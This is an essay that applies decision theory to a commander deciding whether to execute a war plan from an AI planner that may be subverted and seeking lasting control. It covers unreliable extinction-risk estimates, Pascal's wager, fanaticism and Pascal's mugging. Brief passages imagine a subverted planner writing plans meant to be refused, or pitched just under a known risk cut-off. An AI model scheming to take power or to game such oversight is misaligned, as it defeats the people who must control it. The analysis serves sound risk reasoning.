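Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to human extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining a physical model with records of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technical progress and government. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers".

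They support this with a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong track records. Estimates near the top of the expert group were at least 100 times higher than those near the bottom of the forecaster group.

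Track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With one common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of being ahead. With another, it would take about a trillion. A habit of exaggerating small risks is therefore practically undetectable. They suspect such a habit exists, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks.

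They object to using forecasts in public policy, where a government has to justify burdens to the people who bear them, but not to companies and other private decision makers using them. A commander is a public official who risks other people's lives, so the same requirement applies, and a model's estimate of 2% wouldn't meet it.

The argument applies only partly to p. The chance of extinction depends on many uncertainties about technology and politics, while p concerns one system that people can test. Testers can also count past cases in which models exceeded their authority or deceived users. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies almost fully to concealed long-term goals, because there are no confirmed cases outside staged tests and no theory predicts how often training produces such goals.

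Forecasters reply that people who refuse to give numbers use words instead, and that words hide disagreement. Two officers might both call the risk of a plan "negligible" when one means one in a thousand and the other one in a billion. If L is a million times G, they should refuse the plan at the first figure and execute it at the second. Forecasters also point to successful predictions of events with few close precedents. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% about two weeks before the invasion. This is only weak evidence that forecasters can estimate the risk of a hidden objective, because anyone could see troops gathering at the border, and a hidden objective might give no such sign.

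Their better point is that estimates show which evidence would change someone's mind. An officer who puts p at one in a million and another who puts it at 10% can each say in advance how much a failed loyalty test would change their estimate. A commander who declines to estimate p still relies on an estimate. If L is 1,000 times G and q is 5%, anyone who executes the plan because it has the higher expected value is acting as if p were below 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor show that this implied figure has weak support, but so does the figure implied by refusing the plan.

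### Working with a range

A commander who can't defend a single value of p may still be able to defend a range, which is often enough to decide. Suppose the staff can't narrow p beyond 0.5% to 10%. With L at 1,000 and q at 5%, the break-even credence is 2%, which is inside the range, so the staff can't tell whether to execute the plan. If officers rewrite the plan to give the planner less access and q falls to 0.5%, the break-even credence rises to 20%. This is above the whole range, so the commander can execute the plan without a better estimate of p. A danger in refusing can also raise the break-even credence above the range. With s at 0.5% and q still at 5%, it is about 12%.

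The range also shows which tests are worth the time. In the next table, 80% of subverted planners pass the weak test and 25% pass the strong one.

| Evidence | Low end of p | High end of p |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 0.5% | 10% |
| One weak test passed | 0.4% | 8.6% |
| One strong test passed | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Two independent strong tests passed | 0.03% | 0.8% |

Even a perfect result on the weak test can't bring the whole range below 2%, so a staff with a day to spare should spend it on something else. Passing two strong tests can bring the whole range below 2% if the tests are independent. Failing one strong test would raise even the low end of the range to about 7%, and the commander should then refuse.

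Some commanders will prefer to average the range of estimates. This is legitimate when they have grounds for weighting one end against the other, since the expected value of a single plan depends only on the average of p. High estimates then strongly affect the decision. A commander who gives 80% weight to an adviser with a credence of 0.5% and 20% to one with a credence of 10% has an average of 2.4% and should refuse the plan, even though the more trusted adviser would execute it.

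## Does expected value still guide a choice when the loss has no upper limit?

A commander who is unsure about p can average several estimates of it. Averaging works less well for L, the size of the loss. One adviser might think the loss is 1,000 times the gain and another a billion times, while a third thinks it has no upper limit. Losing control for good could deprive humanity of its whole future, and nobody knows how long that future would be.

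Using expected value to guide a choice raises problems under either meaning of an *unbounded* loss. The term can mean an infinite loss, which the absolute version of the argument for refusing assumes, or it can mean that every possible loss is finite but a larger one is always possible.

### An infinite loss

If the loss is infinite, any option with a chance of causing it above zero has an expected value of minus infinity. Executing the plan and refusing it then tie, even if the chance of the loss is 50% from executing and one in a trillion from refusing. Refusing has the higher expected value only if its chance of causing the loss is exactly zero, and no commander could have evidence for that.

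Philosophers know this problem from Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century practical argument for believing in God. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, the possible benefits of belief are so vast that it is rational to bet on them even if God probably doesn't exist. If heaven is infinitely good, any nonzero chance of it has infinite expected value, which outweighs every finite pleasure a believer might give up. The absolute argument for refusing the plan has the same structure, with an infinite loss in place of the infinite reward.

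Critics of Pascal's wager reply that a different god might offer the same reward for different conduct. In one version of this many-gods objection, a perverse god punishes people who bet on him and rewards those who don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, the objection also works with any other source of infinite reward, such as a machine that produced supreme pleasure.

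Refusing the AI's plan could also lead to the unlimited loss. A subverted planner that expected distrust could write a plan so strange that the commander would refuse it and use a staff plan that served the planner better. This is far-fetched, but if the loss is infinite, any chance of it above zero makes the expected value of refusing minus infinity.

The philosopher Alan Hájek develops another objection to the wager. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe has half the believer's chance of heaven, but half of an infinite value is still infinite. The toss is therefore worth as much as belief, and so is any other act that might end in belief. The commander faces the same problem when refusing a plan, even if refusing is safe in itself. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that a successor will execute the refused plan, and r is 0.1%, then refusing carries a one-in-a-billion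 chance of the infinite loss, and its expected value is minus infinity.

The commander doesn't have to believe that the loss is infinite, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reports that Hájek and Michael Smithson call infinite values contagious, because any credence above zero in an infinite value makes the whole expectation infinite. A commander who is almost sure that L is a million, but sees a one-in-a-billion chance that it is infinite, gets the same answer as one who is certain that it is infinite. The modest version of the argument therefore becomes the absolute one for anyone who can't completely rule out the absolute one.

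A natural repair is for the commander to choose the option with the lower chance of the infinite loss, and to consider finite gains and losses only if the chances are equal. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) derives a similar rule for infinite rewards, and the reasoning also applies to losses. Suppose that executing leads to the infinite loss in every case where refusing does, and in some further cases as well. Where both lead to it, they are equally bad. In the remaining cases, taken together, only executing carries any chance of the loss, so refusing is better there, however much the campaign would gain. Refusing is therefore better overall, because it is as good as executing in the first group of cases and better in the second.

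The repair gives sensible answers when r and s are far apart. If r is 0.1% and s is 0.5%, the commander executes the plan, which is also the better choice under the finite formula when L is very large.

The drawback of this repair is that finite gains matter only when two plans carry exactly the same risk of unlimited loss. Suppose one plan has a risk of 0.1% and another has a risk of 0.10001%, a difference of one in ten million, but the riskier plan would save 100,000 more soldiers. The repair would still exclude the riskier plan. Estimates like these are almost never exactly equal, so the number of deaths in a campaign would almost never affect the choice.

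The repair also gives a commander no answer when the comparison is uncertain. If p is between 0.5% and 10% and q is 5%, r is between 0.025% and 0.5%. With s at 0.1%, the staff can't tell which option has the lower chance of the infinite loss, and the repair doesn't allow them to decide by the casualties and territory they can estimate.

Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the danger with a story about the distant future. Humanity has reached the limits of technology and is nearly certain that an infinite good is impossible. It can build a splendid finite utopia or keep researching infinite goods. People who put infinite value first would probably devote nearly all their resources to the research forever. An army that adopted the repair could similarly keep testing its planner no matter how many battles it lost, as long as another test might lower r and the defeats didn't raise s.

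They also consider the reassuring argument that whatever helps humanity survive and flourish is probably good by both finite and infinite standards, so the advice may seldom differ in practice. But the reasons for it would still be very odd, because a commander would protect soldiers mainly for the slight effect their survival might have on the chance of an infinite loss.

### Finite losses with no largest member

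Expected value can also become infinite when every possible outcome is finite. The St. Petersburg paradox, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713, concerns a game in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins a prize that doubles with each flip. To turn it into a game of losses, suppose that a planner's takeover would cause a loss of 2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ, where n can be any whole number from 1 up. There is a one in two chance of losing 2, a one in four chance of losing 4, and so on. The expected loss is

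½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Each possible loss adds 1 to the expected loss, so the sum grows without limit. But the loss is at most 4 in 75% of cases and exceeds 1,000 in only about 0.2%.

A commander might think there is an even chance that people would otherwise have governed themselves for another 2,000 years, a one in four chance of 4,000 years, a one in eight chance of 8,000, and so on. The expected loss is infinite even though each possible future is finite. Multiplying it by r or s still gives infinity, so executing and refusing tie as before.

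The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the original game because no bank could cover every prize. One could likewise object that physics must limit how many people can ever live, and so how much anyone can lose. That may well be true, but because of contagion, the expected loss is still infinite if the commander gives even slight credence to there being no such limit and the possible losses in that case follow the St. Petersburg pattern.

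Even with no largest loss, the expected loss can be finite if probabilities shrink fast enough as losses grow. If a loss of 2ⁿ had a probability of 3⁻ⁿ instead, the terms would be ⅔, 4/9, 8/27 and so on, which add up to 2. But it is very hard to judge whether the real probabilities shrink fast enough, because the losses involved are far larger than any on record.

Measured by its expected loss, which is infinite, a St. Petersburg gamble is also worse than any of its possible outcomes. A commander who minimised expected loss would accept any finite loss, however large, to avoid the gamble, despite knowing that the gamble could only produce a finite loss.

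The philosopher Mark Colyvan has proposed a partial remedy, comparing the options case by case and adding up the differences. Suppose an enemy's planner might cause a St. Petersburg loss whatever the commander does. Because this loss occurs in the same cases whether the commander executes the plan or refuses it, it cancels, and executing comes out ahead by the gain from the campaign. The method fails when executing and refusing lead to such losses in different cases, because the commander would then have to subtract one infinite amount from another, which has no definite result.

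Expected value is an even worse guide when the gains are unlimited too. In the Pasadena game, which Hájek invented with Harris Nover, the player wins if the first heads comes on an odd-numbered flip and pays if it comes on an even one. The amounts are set so that the expected value is 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, or about 0.69. Adding the same terms in a different order can give any other number. A war of survival might resemble this game, since executing the plan could save a free future of any length or end one. The expected value could then depend on the order in which the staff listed the possibilities.

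### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every alternative to expected value also has serious faults. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks favorable, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the day.

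The commander's version uses losses. Let step k be a loss of 10ᵏ with probability 0.99ᵏ.

| Step | Loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 98% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.004% |

Each step seems worse than the one before, because the loss is ten times as large and almost as likely. Most people also think that "worse than" is *transitive*: if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. It follows that step 1,000 is worse than step 0, so the commander should accept a certain loss of 1 to avoid a 0.004% chance of the enormous loss.

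This is not strange if the certain loss is small. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, describes a woman with a slight cough who misses her mother's birthday party because she might have COVID-19 and her grandfather will be there. She is probably right to stay away, even though it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary. But a loss of 1 could stand for the destruction of a city of a million people, and the steps could continue to 5,000, where the probability is about 1.5 × 10⁻²². The commander would then have to sacrifice the city to avoid something that almost certainly would not happen.

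Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if it accepts this conclusion for any certain loss, however large, and any probability, however tiny. Russell calls the same view Negative Fanaticism. On a *timid* theory, at least one step is not worse than the last, because at some point a slight fall in the probability of a loss matters more than any increase in its size. The remaining option is to accept every step and give up transitivity.

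Giving up transitivity would be awkward for a commander who has to choose among three plans, because each might be worse than one of the others, leaving no best plan. Beckstead and Thomas set this option aside, although they think their argument is a fair reason to take it more seriously.

Timidity has some appeal when people gamble with their own lives, since a person might reasonably not care about living ten million years instead of one million. But a commander nearly always chooses for others, and Francis points out in *Summary*, an account of the argument for general readers, that timidity is much harder to accept in such choices. If each ticket saved ten times as many lives as the last, it would seem morally better to take another, however many tickets one already had.

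Recklessness about losses is easy to mistake for ordinary caution. Lara Buchak's theory of risk lets cautious people give extra weight to bad outcomes. In one version, the commander starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability. The value of executing is then −L + (1 − r)²(G + L). With L at 1,000 times G and s at zero, the highest acceptable r falls from 0.1% to about 0.05%. This caution roughly halves the acceptable risk but doesn't limit the effect of a larger L. Beckstead and Thomas observe that timidity about losses requires the opposite of caution, an extreme willingness to gamble when the worst outcomes are very bad.

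The argument for refusing becomes reckless when its defenders answer every reduction in r with a larger L. It isn't reckless when L is 1,000 and r is 0.1%. A timid commander must eventually stop worrying about larger losses, but perhaps only when L is far above 1,000.

### Setting a limit on how bad a loss can be

The simplest way to be timid is to put a limit on value. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer did this in 1728 to solve the St. Petersburg paradox. He argued that twenty million coins are worth no more to a sensible person than ten million, because ten million will satisfy every reasonable desire.

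A limit on losses works the same way. If no loss counts for more than 2²⁰, or about a million, the first 20 terms of the St. Petersburg sum add 20 and all the later terms together add 1, so the expected loss is 21 instead of infinity.

Let M be the largest loss that the commander recognises. When s is zero, the break-even value of r can't fall below G/(G + M). If M is 10,000 times G, that is about 0.01%. The commander should then refuse a plan with a risk of 0.1% and execute one with a risk of 0.001%, however long anyone claims the future will be. The modest argument needs M as an upper limit on L, because without a limit it would also rule out the human staff's plans.

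Standard axioms of decision theory support such a limit. One of them, continuity, requires that if one outcome lies between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is as good as the middle outcome. An infinite loss breaks this rule. A gamble between winning a battle and an infinite loss is worse than losing the battle if the chance of infinite loss is above zero, and better if that chance is zero, so no probability makes the gamble and the lost battle equal. But the axiom can't settle the dispute, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in discussing infinite gains, because anyone who believes in infinite values has a reason to reject it.

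Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness especially hard to believe, because additional years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. A limit can also recommend appalling gambles. Suppose the permanent subjugation of ten billion people is already so close to the limit M that any further harm counts for less than one soldier's life. Two plans each depend on a coin toss. If it lands heads, plan A leads to the subjugation of ten billion people and plan B to that of a trillion times as many. If it lands tails, A saves 1,000 soldiers and B saves 1,001. Under the limit, the commander should choose B, because the one extra soldier saved counts for more than all the additional subjugation.

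Limiting how bad the total loss can count as being would also make the choice depend, strangely, on events elsewhere. If distant civilisations had already suffered terribly, the total might be close to the limit, and a commander who learned of this would have less reason to prevent a disaster on Earth.

No evidence fixes M either, and officers who disagreed about L would probably disagree about M for the same reasons.

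Moral uncertainty could remove the limit. Suppose the commander is 90% confident that badness has a limit and 10% confident that it doesn't, and weights the two views accordingly. The weighted total has no limit, because one of its parts has none. Beckstead and Thomas show that under a popular approach, which applies expected utility to moral uncertainty as it would to any other uncertainty, any credence in a reckless theory, however small, makes a person's preferences reckless. The commander could avoid this by acting only on the theory that seems most likely, but a theory with a credence of 49% might then have no influence on the choice.

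### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to avoid recklessness is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed a cut-off of one in 10,000. He observed that a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying within the next day, although mortality tables put the chance at about one in 10,190. The fact that such men ignore this risk doesn't show that they are right to ignore it.

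The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended modern versions of the idea that a rational person may ignore very small probabilities. Smith argues that no norm of rational choice can demand infinite precision. Everyone agrees that outcomes with a probability of zero don't count, so he concludes that a person may also rationally ignore outcomes with probabilities close enough to zero. How close they must be can differ from one decision to the next.

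Buffon's cut-off would not change the commander's main example, because an r of 0.1% is ten times the cut-off. It would matter for plans that give the planner little access. If p is 2% and q is 0.1%, then r is 0.002%, and the commander could execute the plan even if L were infinite. But if r were 0.011%, just above the cut-off, a large enough L would still justify giving up any gain.

The effect of a cut-off also depends on how people divide up the outcomes. A staff could split a 0.1% risk of disaster into 20 routes, each with a 0.005% chance, and ignore them all. Every arrangement of a shuffled pack of cards is improbable, so the same approach would ignore whichever one came up. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better rule, though they don't endorse it. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and, except to break ties, ignores those at either end whose combined probability is below the cut-off.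 The 20 routes then count together as one 0.1% risk.

With a cut-off at 0.01%, a 0.0101% chance of losing one soldier would still matter more than a 0.0099% chance of losing everyone. Beckstead and Thomas consider this untenable. A cut-off would also be dangerous in practice, because a subverted planner could exploit a known cut-off by writing plans whose apparent risk fell just below it.

Small risks can also add up. If 50 commanders each ignored an independent risk of 0.005%, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 0.25%, which is 25 times Buffon's cut-off. Smith can reply that a government setting policy for all 50 faces a different decision, with its own tolerance. That is reasonable, but it means the government might have to forbid a choice that each commander could rationally make.

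Smith's argument shows at most that people may ignore small probabilities, not that they must. A commander who refused a plan over a one-in-a-billion risk would not break any of Smith's rules. The argument can therefore be used to defend someone who executes a plan, but it doesn't show that someone who refuses is mistaken. Yoaav Isaacs also objects that Smith's principle, combined with another that Smith accepts, sometimes leads people to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

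### Accepting fanaticism

Since timid theories have such costs, some philosophers accept recklessness, which they usually call *fanaticism*. Hayden Wilkinson's main argument for it, as Russell presents it, starts with a choice between a long shot at an enormous good and a certain but modest good. Someone who isn't fanatical will sometimes decline the long shot. But the person choosing may also be uncertain about something the choice can't affect, such as how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. If that uncertainty covers a wide enough range, then once the value of the past is included, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total value, and more likely to reach some totals. Nearly all decision theorists agree that such an option is better.

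But suppose that archaeologists then discovered exactly how well those people lived. Whatever they found, the person would no longer be uncertain and would go back to declining the long shot. So the person knows in advance that more information would lead them to decline, yet must choose the long shot until it arrives. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

Russell replies that fanatics have the same problem. Suppose a fanatical commander must choose between two plans with independent St. Petersburg losses, and prefers plan A because its losses are slightly smaller. If the commander learned exactly how plan B would turn out, they would switch to B whatever the outcome, because any known finite loss is better than an unresolved St. Petersburg gamble. The commander therefore prefers A while knowing that full information about B would always favour B. The principle Wilkinson uses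 against his opponents thus rules out fanaticism too.

A weaker principle, covering only questions with finitely many possible answers, is compatible with fanaticism. Russell shows that, given some further assumptions, it even supports fanaticism about gains or losses. In one of his examples, as in the commander's problem, gains are limited but losses are not. Let the value of a world with n happy lives be −2⁻ⁿ, with negative numbers standing for unhappy lives. An empty world has a value of −1, and no number of happy lives can raise this to 0, so the possible gain is less than 1. A world with 10 unhappy lives has a value of −1,024, and one with 20 has a value of about −1 million.

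Russell uses the example to show that caution about gains can lead to fanaticism about losses. Suppose a fixed amount of good or bad far away should never change a choice here. Then someone who prefers one happy life for certain to an even chance of none or two must also prefer an empty world to an even chance of one happy life or one unhappy life. The same reasoning applies at every lower level, and each further unhappy life has to count for more than the last. The commander could avoid this by letting distant facts affect the choice, but that seemed strange when a limit on losses required it. Russell thinks every consistent view is strange, and he doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

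Accepting fanaticism wouldn't necessarily mean the commander should refuse, because with a large enough loss the answer still depends on whether r is higher than s. It would also make the commander easy to manipulate, because anyone who could describe a large enough disaster could change the decision, as in the puzzle known as Pascal's mugging.

### When L is finite but very large

If L has a definite finite value, none of these paradoxes arises, because the value of executing minus the value of refusing is (1 − r)G − (r − s)L, which is always an ordinary number. But a very large L magnifies small errors in r and s. In the next table, G is 1, r is 0.1%, and s differs by only 0.02 percentage points between the columns.

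| L | Advantage of executing, when s = 0.09% | Advantage of executing, when s = 0.11% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| 10,000 | About 0 | +2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | −99 | +101 |

If L is 1,000, the commander should execute in either case, but if L is a million, the same small difference in s turns a disadvantage of 99 campaigns into an advantage of 101. To get a reliable answer, the staff would have to estimate the gap between r and s to within about one in a million. They could not come close to that precision, since the median estimates of experts and forecasters in the 2022 tournament on extinction risk differed by more than two percentage points.

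Uncertainty about L itself has a similar effect. Suppose the commander is 99% confident that L is 1,000 and gives 1% to a billion. The average is

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 10 million.

When s is zero, the break-even risk falls from about one in 1,000 to about one in 10 million. The figure the commander thinks is 99% likely to be right barely affects the result. Lowering the credence in the larger figure from 1% to 0.5% would halve the average, but few people could say which credence the evidence supports.

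Some choices don't need such precision. If the staff can remove a network connection from the plan without weakening the attack or creating new dangers, the revised plan turns out at least as well in every case and better in some. The commander should prefer it to the original whether L is 1,000, a billion or infinite.

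## Is the argument a case of Pascal's mugging?

*Pascal's mugging* is a thought experiment about a person whom any stranger can exploit by naming large enough stakes. Reasoning is *Pascalian* when a tiny probability decides the matter only because the stakes are enormous. A critic could say that refusing the plan is Pascalian because the commander gives up a real advantage in a war to avoid a very unlikely machine takeover.

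### A wallet and a pint of beer

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. One arrow means a power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion levels high, and four give a vastly larger number. The threat is almost certainly a lie. But even if the probability that it was true were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability would make hardly any difference.

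Some theories of ideal reasoning halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that could generate it. A very short program can produce a number as large as 3↑↑↑↑3, so the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried about AIs that reason this way, because they would lack the instinct that makes a person laugh at the stranger, and he had no solution that satisfied him.

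Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, used a promise instead of a threat, and much smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back more the next day. Pascal sees perhaps a one in 1,000 chance of getting ten times the money. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the money, but Pascal trusts this offer much less because he doubts that the mugger is so rich. Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger doesn't dispute this reasoning. The mugger instead claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The promise has an expected value of 100 happy days and the wallet is worth one to Pascal, so he hands over the wallet.

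Pascal could have answered the second offer as he answered the first if his credence had fallen tenfold whenever the promise grew tenfold, because the mugger would then have gained nothing by promising more. One proposed rule does this by setting the chance that anyone can affect 10ⁿ people at roughly one in 10ⁿ.

The probability in these stories is tiny, and the mugger chooses the stakes and can always name larger ones. He offers only his word as evidence, so anybody else could rob Pascal in the same way. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that a person who gave in to such threats would have no acceptable outcomes left once other people found out.

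Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with a threat to humanity's future. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret group is about to release a plague that would kill everyone. He claims that the brewery also makes vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, which makes one in a quadrillion for the whole story. But the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years and support ten quadrillion more people, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway, but the pint still saves a tenth of a life in expectation, so he pays.

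The stranger then warns Pascal that the future will keep mugging him forever, because every act carries some risk of ending humanity. If he drives to one shop, he might hit a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the shop's calming blue packaging might prevent some future leader from doing something rash, and he proposes to treat all such risks as equal. But they almost certainly aren't exactly equal, and with stakes this large, even the smallest difference would determine what he should do.

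A commander who counted the loss in Balfour's way would have the same trouble. If the AI's plan would save 8,000 lives and the loss is ten quadrillion lives, a difference in risk of about one in a trillion outweighs the lives saved. The commander would even have to send a supply convoy by whichever road was less likely to delay a diplomat, because a delay might change the risk by that much.

### How small is the commander's probability?

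*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that people have said little about how small a probability must be for an argument to count as a mugging. In the commander's main example, r is 0.1%, which is ten trillion times the credence that Bostrom's Pascal gives to the mugger's promise.

People routinely guard against risks much smaller than 0.1%. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and engine failures cause fatal crashes on fewer than one flight in a million. Even so, airlines use aircraft that can fly on one engine, and pilots rehearse failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off. A pilot who skipped the planning would almost certainly land safely, but nobody considers the planning a case of Pascal's mugging. Engineers inspect buildings, although perhaps only one in a million collapses each year. Astronomers look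 for asteroids that could devastate the planet, although the chance of one hitting in any given century is only between one in a million and one in ten million.

Voting is a more doubtful example. In an election with more than ten million voters, one vote usually has less than a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, and many people think it is worth casting because the result affects so many others. But voters also help keep democracy going, which gives them a reason to vote even if they never decide an election.

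The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill make a similar point about cyclists, who run about a one-in-a-million risk of dying every 35 miles and aren't being fanatical when they wear helmets (quoted in Thorstad, 2025, *The nontrivial probability gambit*). In an economic model, Growiec and Prettner let the risk of extinction from AI rise over time but capped it at one in a million. An ideal government would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it. The share was largest when the government discounted the future very little and AI brought rapid growth, so the result depends heavily on the size of the future at stake.

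These examples show that a precaution isn't foolish just because the risk is small. They give less support to a precaution based on an invented one-in-a-million figure for a war plan. Engineers have records of failed engines and know how engines break, but nobody has a record of planners seizing power, so an estimate of r could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Helmets and briefings also take little money or time, while refusing the plan might mean losing a campaign.

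### Would refusing make the difference?

In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) argues that the probability that counts is the chance that a person's own act prevents the catastrophe. He was answering people who say that work on AI safety can't be a mugging because AI is quite likely to cause a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, a commander who thinks the planner is probably subverted can't dismiss the charge of Pascal's mugging just because p is far higher than one in a quadrillion.

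In Thornley's example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to rig the coin in return for a passerby's wallet. The 50% chance of hell doesn't make the stranger any more believable, and paying him is still absurd.

The commander's formula already makes part of this correction, because r is p times q. Suppose the commander is 50% sure that the planner is subverted (p), but the plan only chooses a convoy's route, and following it would have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the lasting loss if the planner is subverted (q). Then r is one in two billion, and refusing is better only if the loss is more than about two billion times the gain. The high value of p hardly helps the case for refusing because q is so small.

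The rest of the correction depends on what a subverted planner would do after a refusal. Suppose p is 10% and q is 5%, so that r is 0.5%. With L at 1,000, executing has an expected value of about −4, and if refusing ended the danger, the commander should refuse. But the army may already use the same planner for supply and intelligence, and other commanders may go on executing its plans. If a subverted planner would still gain lasting control in 4.9% of cases after this refusal, refusing carries a risk of 0.49% and has an expected value of −4.9. Executing is then better by about 0.9, because refusing lowers the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, and that reduction is worth less than the campaign. The reduction is still one in 10,000, a much larger chance than the ones pilots plan for, so the case for refusing is poor but not Pascalian.

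Thornley thinks AI safety passes his test, because almost anyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. A commander has more direct influence, at least over this plan, since nobody will execute it without an order. But if the planner has many other users, that order may have little effect on whether the planner ever takes control.

Commenters on Thornley's post pointed out that the argument often concerns what a government should do, and that many acts with tiny effects can add up to a large one. If 1,000 commanders each accepted an independent risk of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one lasting loss would be about 1%, which is too high to count as Pascalian. But a ban would also forfeit the gains from all 1,000 campaigns, so the balance between gain and loss stays the same. A government can therefore show that the probability isn't tiny and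 still find that a ban gives up too much.

Another reader objected that the stranger in the alley either fixes the coin or does nothing, whereas people who try to prevent an AI disaster may cause one. Refusing a plan can also cause the lasting loss it is meant to prevent. It might lead to defeat in a war of survival, alert a subverted planner to the staff's suspicions, or push the army towards a less thoroughly tested planner. If defeat adds 0.05% to the risk of a lasting loss and the other effects add 0.03%, then s is 0.08%. With L at 1,000, the threshold for r rises from 0.1% to about 0.18%, so the commander should execute a plan with an r of 0.1%.

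The commander has some evidence about both the planner and the enemy, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if these opposite risks were equal and cancelled out. Treating opposite risks as cancelling is sensible when there is no evidence on either side. For example, one reader of Yudkowsky's post observed that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might somehow cause endless suffering outside our universe, but might as easily prevent it, which is a good reason to keep typing.

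### Who decides how large the loss is?

The argument differs from Pascal's mugging because the commander can count the people at stake, who already exist, instead of relying on a number the mugger made up. If a plan would save 8,000 lives, the world's present population makes L a million times G, so an r of 0.1% rules the plan out even if we ignore future generations.

The more important the campaign is, the sooner the case for refusing depends on counting future generations. For a plan that would save eight million lives, L is only 1,000 times G on this count, so an r of 0.1% is at the threshold. Someone who wants a clear verdict against the plan will then be tempted to add future generations to L, but nobody can count them.

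Thorstad criticises a way of arguing that makes this temptation worse. When someone doubts a bold claim, its defenders reply that it must have at least a 1% chance of being true, and that even this small chance matters because the stakes are so high. Thorstad answers that anyone can make more such claims, for example that a dictator called Carol will torture all living beings for a very long time. Most bold claims about the far future exclude one another, so most of them must have very low probabilities, and anyone who assigns 1% to one of them should justify that probability.

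He adds that the reply gets weaker each time people use it. A defender of refusal might ask us to grant a 1% chance that the planner is subverted, a 1% chance that the plan would let it seize power, and a 1% chance that nobody could ever undo this. The product is one in a million, which breaks even only when L is a million. The defender could also ask for a 1% chance that the future will be enormous, but this divides that future's weight in the calculation by 100.

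Richard Chappell, one of the philosophers whom Thorstad criticises, replies that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so neither side can insist that only the other has to supply arguments. He also thinks a rough estimate above zero is often better than treating an uncertain possibility as impossible. That seems right, but the commander still has no particular number to use. Thorstad's criticism most weakens estimates of q and of how long a loss would last. Tests and incidents give some support to a p of 1%, while the case for q rests mainly on scenarios.

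*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), which discusses dangers like those once feared from experiments at the CERN laboratory, proposes a stricter standard. People should let an enormous expected loss sway them only if they are confident of a lower limit on the loss's probability and an upper limit on its size. They should also look for other dangers with an expected loss at least as large. Suppose the commander is sure that p and q are each at least 0.5%, so that r is at least 0.0025%. At the lowest r, the expected loss could be as much as 25 times the gain if the upper limit on L is a million, but at most a fortieth of the gain if the limit is 1,000. The commander would also have to compare the planner with other dangers, such as an enemy's planner or a nuclear escalation that the staff's own plan might provoke.

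### Planted doubt and warnings of ruin

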